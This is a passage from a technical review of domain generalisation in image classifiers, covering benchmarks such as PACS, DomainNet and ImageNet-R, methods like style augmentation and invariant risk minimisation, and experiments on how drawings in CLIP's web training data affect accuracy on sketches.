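Their AlexNet figures from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest. Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a ResNet-50 in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023). The table shows both sets of results as percentages of images classified correctly. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In the "final layer" columns, the encoder stayed frozen while the final layer learned from the three training styles.

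| Held-out style | AlexNet, final layer | AlexNet, whole network | ResNet-50, final layer | ResNet-50, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 86.8 | 87.7 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Painting | 59.8 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoon | 56.2 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketch | 46.4 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The photo row is weak evidence about unseen styles, because the encoders had already learned from over a million photographs. Training them further on paintings, cartoons and sketches made almost no difference. The average of the four accuracies therefore includes one round in which the test style is not really unseen.

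The frozen ResNet-50 did no better than the frozen AlexNet on sketches, although it was far better on photographs. Retraining the whole ResNet-50 on photographs, paintings and cartoons raised its score on sketches by 31 points, so the encoder must have learned something from those three styles that carried over. Yu and colleagues also measured how far each style lies from ImageNet, using a standard distance that compares the means and covariances of image features. The distance was 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and retraining the encoder helped more for styles farther from ImageNet.

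These scores, like any accuracy figures, do not identify a shortcut. That would require an experiment that changes only one cue, for example by removing colour from the training images.

### DomainNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

PACS is small and has only seven classes. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet, which has 345 classes and about 0.6 million images in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles, photographs and sketches. When Yu and colleagues trained networks on clipart, infographics and paintings, accuracy was 60.8% on photographs, 48.0% on sketches and 11.1% on doodles. Training on photographs, sketches and doodles gave 58.2% on clipart, 47.5% on paintings and 19.2% on infographics. Average accuracy over DomainNet combines styles on which networks work moderately well with styles on which they mostly fail.

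A single domain can also contain several styles. The "art" domain of Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, contains sketches, paintings and ornamentation, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Holding out this domain removes all of these styles from training at once.

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are only test sets. They contain new images of ImageNet classes, which researchers use to test classifiers already trained on ImageNet. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale. It contains over 50,000 sketches, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

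Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched Flickr for words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo", paid workers to filter the results, and had graduate students check what was left. They also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two test sets overlap. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so a classifier trained only on ImageNet has seen few images in these styles.

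A ResNet-50 was 92.1% accurate on photographs of the 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. (Kirichenko and colleagues reported a lower figure, 23.8%, probably because their network could choose among all 1,000 classes.) Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images, again mostly photographs, raised ImageNet-R accuracy only to 37.2%. A much deeper network, ResNet-152, reached 41.3%. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could also help, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains drawings and other renditions. These results date from 2020, and the networks are small by current standards, but the results suggest that more photographs alone did little to improve accuracy on other styles.

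### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, using different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test covering nine methods, including ERM, and seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

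No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result the paper lists.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. The augmentation changed colours at random and turned a tenth of the training images grey, which makes colour a less reliable cue. Ordinary training in DomainBed therefore already included a mild remedy for one likely shortcut. The specialised methods added little to this recipe, but the result doesn't show that training on unaltered images is enough.

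#### Choosing a model without the test style

Choosing among the 20 combinations of settings is normally easy with a validation set from the test distribution, but here the test style is supposed to be unknown.

Suppose that colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training style and 80% in another, while shape matches it in 75% of images in both. On a validation set with equal numbers of images from the two styles, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule scores 75%. In the test style, colour matches the label in only 10% of images, so the colour rule scores 10%, while the shape rule still scores 75%. Choosing a network by validation accuracy therefore selects the colour shortcut, even if the training method has also produced a network that uses shape.

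DomainBed compares three ways of choosing:

- With validation images from the training styles, ERM's average accuracy was 67.0%.
- Researchers can instead leave out each training style in turn and keep the settings that work best on the omitted styles. This gave 63.8%. Most of the drop came from a dataset of coloured digits that resembles the example above.
- Choosing on images from the test style gave 68.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this only for comparison, because it uses information that the method should not have.

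They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. A rule does not fully solve the problem, because researchers can still narrow the range of settings after seeing test results. Yu and colleagues estimated how much seeing those results can raise accuracy. In one DomainNet test, choosing settings by their results on the test style raised accuracy by 0.82 points when each style could have its own settings, and by 0.53 points when three styles had to share settings. They recommend testing each trained network on several unseen styles.

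### Later tests

DomainBed did not make all results reproducible or comparable. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds led to different settings and so did not reproduce its published results. Baseline results also vary between papers. For a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on PACS, Yu and colleagues obtained 85.3% in their own run, while *DISPEL* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) lists 86.4%. These figures differ by 1.1 points, so a claimed improvement of one point is smaller than the difference between the baselines.

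Yu and colleagues then repeated the comparison of ten methods with encoders pretrained without labels. The usual ResNet-50 is pretrained on ImageNet's class labels, so a method might score well by preserving that knowledge rather than by generalising from the training styles. With the new encoders, RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. The new rankings also agreed better with those from networks trained from scratch, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking.

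SWAD came first in every ranking. It averages the network's parameters over a stretch of training, which tends to find solutions whose loss changes little when the parameters change slightly. With the usual pretraining, it raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.1% on PACS and from 40.9% to 46.5% on DomainNet. It also beat ERM on both datasets with the two encoders pretrained without labels. DomainBed's finding about its original methods therefore does not extend to all later ones. But SWAD does not use style labels or target any particular cue, so its success is not evidence that it removed a shortcut.

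Plain training (ERM) has also improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed. It also proves that pooling all the training data is not optimal when the relation between images and labels differs between domains. This proof probably matters less for drawings, since a dog is labelled "dog" in every style.

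#### Models pretrained on web images

Models pretrained on web images and captions score much higher. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested many methods on OpenCLIP, an open model of this kind. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out styles. "No further training" means the model only compared each image with the class names. The CLIPood method keeps the network close to its pretrained state.

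| Training | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 97.0% | 59.5% |
| ERM on the other styles | 85.2% | 50.5% |
| CLIPood on the other styles | 96.8% | 63.6% |
| Training on all styles, including the test style | 97.2% | 70.4% |

On PACS, the best methods leave almost no gap between seen and held-out styles, but the web-pretrained model did just as well without further training. Ordinary training on three styles made it about 12 points worse on the fourth. A high PACS score therefore does not establish that such a model generalised from three styles to a fourth, particularly since its web data probably contained drawings. On DomainNet, CLIPood still has a gap of about 7 points between seen and held-out styles.

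Teterwak and colleagues looked for images that the pretrained model had not already learned well. Before any further training, they measured how closely the model's representation of each image matched its representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They excluded images that matched very poorly, many of which had wrong labels, and images that matched very closely, which often contained the class name as text. On the remaining DomainNet images, CLIPood scored 78.9% where the match was good and 33.9% where it was poor.

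They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new general features. That may be true, but the poorly matched images were also inherently harder to classify. Even a network trained on the test style scored 48.8% on them, compared with 81.6% on the well-matched images, so difficulty could account for most of the gap.

### Style augmentation

If a shortcut depends on style, an obvious remedy is to vary the style during training. Many methods do this with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which treats the style of an image as a set of simple statistics. In a convolutional network, each channel of a layer is a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Let $u$ be one channel for a photograph and $v$ the same channel for a painting, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. AdaIN computes

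$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(u,v)=\sigma(v)\,\frac{u-\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}+\mu(v)$$

Adaptive instance normalisation replaces the mean and standard deviation of each channel of the photograph's features with those of the painting. If a channel of the photograph has the values 1, 3, 3, 1, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the result is 3, 7, 7, 3. The high values stay in the same places, so the layout stays the same while the overall level and contrast change. A second network can turn the altered features back into a picture.

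MixStyle skips that last step and alters the features inside the classifier during training. Instead of replacing the statistics, it blends those of two training images:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\mu(u)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(v),\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\sigma(u)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(v)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example becomes 2, 5, 5, 2. The label stays the same, so the classifier has to give the same answer for several versions of one image. The method adds no computation after training.

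MixStyle blends the feature statistics of two images, so each blended value lies between the two originals. If a channel's mean is 2 in photographs and 5 in paintings, MixStyle can produce any mean from 2 to 5, but not the 9 that sketches might have.

#### Measured gains

On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on photographs repainted by style transfer raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 41.5% but lowered its accuracy on photographs by one point. Combining two other augmentations, one of which distorts images by disturbing the weights of an image-processing network, raised ImageNet-R accuracy to 46.8%. On ImageNet-Sketch, *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) used random filters to change local texture and raised AlexNet's accuracy from 10.3% to 18.1%. An AlexNet trained on stylised ImageNet scored 17.6%, so changing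 texture helped even without realistic artistic styles.

Augmentation seems to help most when there is only one training style. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on one PACS style at a time and tested it on the other three. Generating new styles and penalising the network when its predictions changed with them raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 65.8%. Networks trained only on photographs still averaged about 50% on the other three styles.

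The gains are uneven across held-out styles. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) improved results on all four PACS styles, most of all on sketches. *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports clear gains on paintings and sketches but a slight loss on photographs. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), which trains networks to transform images from one domain to another, beat the other methods it tested by nearly two points on average, largely because it gained almost seven points on sketches.

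An average gain of two points on PACS can mean a large gain on one style and very little on the others. This would make sense if augmentation weakens colour and texture cues, since sketches lack both. But sketch scores are also the least stable. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 result had an uncertainty of 2.5 points for sketches, compared with 0.1 for photographs.

Some ways of augmenting images can create new shortcuts. Fu and colleagues found that a masked autoencoder trained to reconstruct the same stylised image it receives can learn to copy the style's texture without learning more about the content. They call this a second-order shortcut.

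In *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Almouradi and Aptoula (July 2026) raised a different objection to blending statistics over a whole image. An aerial photograph may show water, ships and pavement, each with its own appearance, so a global blend can give ships the look of water. They instead blended each labelled region separately. Mean average precision reached 71.5%, 5.0 points above ERM and 1.3 points above the best global method. Most of the gain over ERM came from augmentation in general, and blending by region added a little. They tested on three collections of aerial images, not drawings.

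#### Moving test images to a common style

Augmentation changes only the training images. *ConstStyle* (Tran, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) also changes the test images. It maps all training images to one common style, trains the classifier on the result, and moves each new image towards that style before classifying it. The aim is to reduce the difference in style that the classifier has to handle.

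Tran and colleagues report an advantage of up to 19.82% over the next best method when few training styles are available. This is the most favourable case, so the gain may be smaller for other held-out styles. They also found that networks trained on fewer styles sometimes did better on an unseen one. Part of their evidence is a set of feature plots in which training on a single domain gives cleaner class boundaries. This is consistent with the theory of training on several styles, which predicts a benefit only if the added styles break a shortcut.

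If such a mapping changes only means and contrasts, as AdaIN does, it can make the features of a sketch statistically closer to those of a photograph, but it cannot add fur that the artist left out. A classifier that relies on fur would still fail.

### Invariance across training styles

Another family of methods looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training style. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) states the aim most directly. Let $R_d$ be the average loss on style $d$, $h$ the encoder and $w$ the final layer. IRM seeks

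$$\min_{h,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ h)\ \text{ for every } d$$

The constraint requires the same final layer to be the best possible for each training style separately. In the earlier example, colour matched the label in 90% of images in one style and 80% in the other. For a classifier that uses only colour, the best log-odds are $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ in the first style and $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.4$ in the second, so no single final layer is best for both. For shape, the log-odds are $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.1$ in both styles, so an encoder that passes on only shape satisfies the constraint.

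On DomainBed's coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training domains. When they chose on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Training with IRM could apparently produce a better classifier, but validation on the training domains did not select it. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 84.4% on PACS, slightly below ERM, and 35.7% on DomainNet, more than 5 points below ERM.

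IRM's constraint also has no effect on a shortcut that all the training styles share, because an encoder that uses the shortcut satisfies the constraint. For example, colour may be a shortcut in photographs, paintings and cartoons alike.

Other methods make the features of the training styles resemble each other without requiring that the same final layer be best for all of them. CORAL, which matches their means and covariances, scored 86.0% on PACS and 41.8% on DomainNet, each within 0.6 points of ERM. DANN trains a second network to predict the style from the features, and trains the encoder to make that prediction impossible. C-DANN, a variant that does this separately for each class, scored 82.8% on PACS, about 3 points below ERM, though with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Making the features of dogs similar across three training styles therefore did not ensure that dogs in a fourth style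 would have similar features too.

DISPEL tries to remove style-specific features without style labels. It leaves the trained network unchanged and learns which features to mask for each image while keeping the network's predictions on training images roughly the same. Chang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 86.4% to 88.2% on PACS and from 41.2% to 44.1% on DomainNet. These gains are larger than those of most invariance methods in DomainBed. However, a feature that barely affects predictions on the training styles can still be useful for a new one, like the second coordinate in the earlier example of two tight clusters. Masking such a feature could lower accuracy on the new style.

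### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given a label, $p(x\mid y)$, and chooses

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, the method adds random noise to it, and the model predicts that noise once for each class, given the label "dog", then "elephant", and so on. The method repeats this with different noise and chooses the class with the smallest average error.

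A generative classifier is meant to avoid gradient starvation. It has to model the whole image, including an elephant's outline, so it cannot rely on the skin alone. Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this on a text dataset. An ordinary classifier's gradients soon became very small on examples that fitted the shortcut, but the generative classifier's did not.

All models were trained from scratch, and their settings were chosen without using the test distribution. On the task with land birds and water birds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 32.2% with ERM to 79.4% with the generative classifier. For hair colour in photographs of faces, it rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, although an ordinary network trained with rebalanced classes did almost as well, at 68.9%. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The generative classifier also did best on satellite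 images and online comments, but its ordinary test accuracy on the comments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Size probably does not explain the gains, because larger ResNets did no better on the bird task and the text classifiers had matching designs and sizes in one comparison. The method's main practical problem is that it needs several passes through a large network for every class, which Li, Kumar and Pathak consider too much computation to be practical at present.

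They also studied a simple case that helps predict when the approach should work. A reliable cue has a mean of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut has size $B$ and the correct sign in 90% of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, gives each independent cue a weight equal to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the weights are

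$$w_{\text{reliable}}=\frac{2}{0.15^2}\approx 89,\qquad w_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}\approx\frac{4.4}{B}$$

Unlike in the gradient-descent examples, the size of the shortcut then doesn't affect the score, because $B$ cancels out. The shortcut contributes 4.4 to the score and the reliable cue contributes about 89.

If the reliable cue has a standard deviation of 0.6, its average contribution falls to 5.6, and the classifier is right only about 63% of the time when the shortcut points to the wrong class. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments with limited data, this generative classifier consistently did worse than an ordinary linear classifier once the reliable cue was this noisy.

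None of the five benchmarks involves a change from photographs to drawings, so the generative classifier's gains may not carry over to unseen artistic styles. In the simple case, this classifier favours cues that vary little within a class. An elephant's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle, but its skin may look much the same across photographs, in which case the classifier could favour the skin over the outline.

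## Experiments that control which styles web-scale training contains

Models pretrained on web images did well on PACS without further training, either because they generalise to unseen styles or because their training data already included drawings. Experiments can distinguish these explanations by controlling which images go into the training data and training again. Most of these experiments use CLIP, a design that OpenAI introduced in 2021.

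CLIP learns from images paired with their captions. One encoder turns each image into a vector $u$, and another turns each caption into a vector $v$ of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates right from wrong pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the captions in the batch taking the place of classes. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

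*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for a small CLIP model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model correctly classified 63.38% of ImageNet photographs and 42.32% of ImageNet-Sketch images. Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 did better on photographs (76.6%) but classified only 22.4% of the sketches correctly. CLIP seemed to have largely solved the problem of generalising to unseen styles, on which years of work on training methods had made little progress.

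### Captions, loss or data

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time and the loss.

Networks that do better on photographs usually do better on sketches too, so comparing raw accuracy would be misleading. Fang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks on a new test set from their accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is how far it exceeds that prediction:

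$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

For example, the curve predicts that a network with 68% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. If the network scored 44% instead, its effective robustness would be 30 points.

To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP on the images with these captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's model. This is a weak test for drawings, because the caption-trained network classified only 2.7% of sketches correctly, leaving little room for a difference to show.

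Their other comparison used about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP does become more robust when trained on these. They pretrained a network on the images without the captions, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. Its accuracy averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the test phrases, or using losses like CLIP's on ImageNet alone, made little difference. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

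Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, but they do not establish which property of the distribution matters. It could be the variety of the photographs or simply the presence of drawings in the training data.

### Removing near-duplicates

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a simple form of the second possibility, that CLIP had seen the test images or very similar ones. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate in its training data and 35% on those without a similar image.

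For each test sketch, they then found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one, and retrained CLIP. They measured similarity as the cosine between the images' feature vectors from an existing CLIP model. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. The ImageNet curve predicts about 14%, so the deleted images explained around 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP had exceeded that prediction.

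Teterwak and colleagues later found that similarity between images was also a weaker predictor of success than how well the pretrained model already matched an image to its class name.

The pruning left many sketches in the training data. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, the procedure removed close matches to it but kept drawings of other animals and objects. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured accuracy on an unseen style. To do that, they would have needed a reliable way to find every sketch in a web-scale collection.

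### Sorting 200 million images by style

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a tool for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). It sorts images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. Natural images are mostly photographs and keep fine texture. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have simplified or flat texture. Ambiguous cases include collages, images that are mainly text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand.

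One researcher labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M (a deduplicated version of LAION-400M) and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original in 93% of cases. The team used 13,000 labelled images to train style classifiers, starting from a large CLIP model.

They kept an image only if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold at which it was right 98% of the time on validation images. At this threshold, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. The filtering produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million, and left out the other 64% of LAION-200M.

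The classifiers also confirmed that web data contain many drawings. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset from 2023, so most had survived the removal of near-duplicates.

The test sets also mixed natural images and renditions. Of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, the labeller judged 859 to be renditions, 22 natural and 119 ambiguous. About a tenth of DomainNet's paintings counted as natural, and about a tenth of its photographs as renditions. The team applied the strict classifiers to the test sets too, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

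#### Training with and without renditions

They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on four datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data, about 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
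| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The design, loss and number of images stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on having drawings in its training data.

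On the original test sets, the model trained only on natural images scored 21.98% on renditions, about 4 points more than on the cleaned sets. The models trained with renditions scored about the same on both. Photographs among the renditions in the original tests probably raised the first model's score. But the strict threshold also removes borderline pictures such as realistic paintings, so the cleaned tests contain the renditions whose texture differs most from a photograph's.

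The team repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. The ratio was around 1 or higher for natural test sets and about 0.4 for most rendition sets, and it hardly changed with dataset size.

Extra photographs can still improve accuracy when the ratio is constant. If the model trained on random images improves from 20% to 40%, a ratio of 0.4 implies that the model trained only on natural images improves from 8% to 16%. The gap doubles from 12 to 24 percentage points. On renditions, the model trained only on natural images had effective robustness close to that of ImageNet-trained networks, although it was trained on more than 40 times as many images as ImageNet contains.

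To check the older results, the researchers also removed non-natural images from ImageNet and trained ResNet-50s on the rest. Accuracy did not change significantly, so the few drawings in ImageNet had done little to raise earlier scores on sketches.

#### Mixing natural images and renditions

In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with a fixed number of natural images and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Models therefore learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings, even if they need some drawings to use those features well. This is consistent with the refitting experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

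The table also suggests that the benefit of adding renditions levels off. Going from 13 to 16 million renditions added only 1.3 points, and the random sample did nearly as well with perhaps 4.5 to 8 million, although its many ambiguous images may also have helped.

The best mixture of natural images and renditions is unclear because the recommended range is one to three natural images per rendition in the paper's text, but one to three renditions per natural image in a figure caption. Only an even split fits both. "Best" also means weighting accuracy on the two kinds of image equally, so someone who mostly classifies photographs would want a different mixture.

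#### Limits of the experiment

All the CLIP models used the same small vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The researchers expect the result to hold with other designs and larger datasets, because Fang and colleagues found that design and loss matter little and because the ratio was stable. That is reasonable, but 57 million images is a small fraction of the roughly two billion in LAION-2B, which several later CLIP models were trained on.

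At the style classifiers' 98% precision, about a million of the images in LAION-Natural would not belong there, and some of them would be drawings. Accuracy on a style completely absent from the training data might therefore be lower than 17.81%.

The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each dataset. If LAION-Rendition contains many pictures of the tested classes, part of the gain comes from training on more examples of those objects rather than on their style. The small change on natural images makes this less likely to explain the whole gain.

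The comparison is relevant to texture bias because renditions are defined by their flat texture, but colour and background change too, so the experiment does not identify which cue failed. The paper concludes only that adding natural images is not enough to remove all the effects of shortcut learning.

### Holding out one style among several

The mixtures contained all kinds of renditions, including sketches, cartoons and paintings, so the gain from 17.81% to 42.07% does not show whether cartoons and paintings help a model with sketches it has never seen. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet. They kept the total number of images similar and always tested on the same classes of sketches.

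| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
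| Photographs, four other styles and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and quick doodles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points from 19.5%. The added data included no sketches, so the model had generalised to an unseen style. The gain closed about two fifths of the gap to the 44.3% that the model reached after training on sketches of the tested classes. Results for clipart were similar, with 27.4% accuracy when the style was unseen and 36.6% when training included clipart of the tested classes.

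Unlike a single benchmark score, these figures show whether a model classifies sketches well because its training data included sketches or because it can generalise from other styles. Training on sketches is enough for someone who wants to label ordinary sketches, but it does not ensure that the model will work on styles missing from the web data.

#### Style as a shortcut

Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut in which any sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen as sketches. A model that has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs may then label a sketched dog "cat" because the image is a sketch.

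They tested this by replacing those sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. The supposed shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may account for some of the rise, but the result fits the explanation well.

It may also explain why pruning near-duplicates lowered CLIP's performance so little in 2023. The pruned data still contained sketches of many other things, much like the training set that gave 36.9% here. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP combined those sketches with photographs of the tested classes, though they say other factors could have contributed.

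#### Doodles and aligned features

The approach failed on DomainNet's quick doodles, even when the model had seen doodles of some classes. One model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Its feature vectors for doodles were separate from those for other styles. Captions such as "a quickdraw of a cat" could have caused this separation, so Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with captions that did not mention style.

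The doodles' vectors then lay much closer to those of the other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. Bringing the styles together in the final feature space was therefore not enough. In earlier layers, the model still shared fewer neurons between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires shared processing throughout the network, but their evidence is correlational because they did not vary the amount of sharing and measure the effect.

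Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved with more styles but still performed worse than CLIP. The researchers suggest that richer captions may explain the difference. If so, language matters more than Fang and colleagues found.

### Making a trained model forget styles

Retraining a large model without one style is expensive. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead tried to erase what a trained CLIP model had learned about DomainNet. They continued training the model on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general capabilities, while training its encoder to prevent a small added classifier from distinguishing DomainNet images from random noise.

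Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its clipart from 64.3% to 53.0%. Son and colleagues treat the altered model as an approximation of one that never saw these styles, and report that existing fine-tuning methods did much worse on it. The approximation is rough, because the model seems to have lost something specific to DomainNet rather than to sketches in general. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%.

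They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Performance was worse on datasets less like ImageNet. Its correlation with a combined score for unfamiliar images and unfamiliar class names was $-0.756$, but its correlation with the image score alone was only $-0.099$. The pattern therefore depends mostly on the class names and provides little evidence about styles.

### Distortions that are new to web-trained models

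Another option is to create images that web data are unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) altered ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding them from hundreds of small unrelated pictures, cutting them into bent vertical lines, or covering them with stickers. They compared 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people.

These results are more encouraging than those with renditions. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, although people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. Choosing from 16 possible answers, a large vision transformer first trained on LAION-2B correctly classified 51.2% of images with vertical lines and 69.8% of those with a digital glitch effect. Fine-tuning on the same distortions raised these scores to 93.6% and 96.8%. The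 distorted images therefore contained much more usable information than the model could extract before it had trained on the distortions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, and not merely because they have seen more kinds of it. Their experiment supports this for distorted photographs. Drawings are a different kind of test because a pencil sketch of a dog shows no real fur, whereas a photograph of a dog covered in stickers still shows patches of it.

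## Field cases: detectors of AI-generated images and content filters

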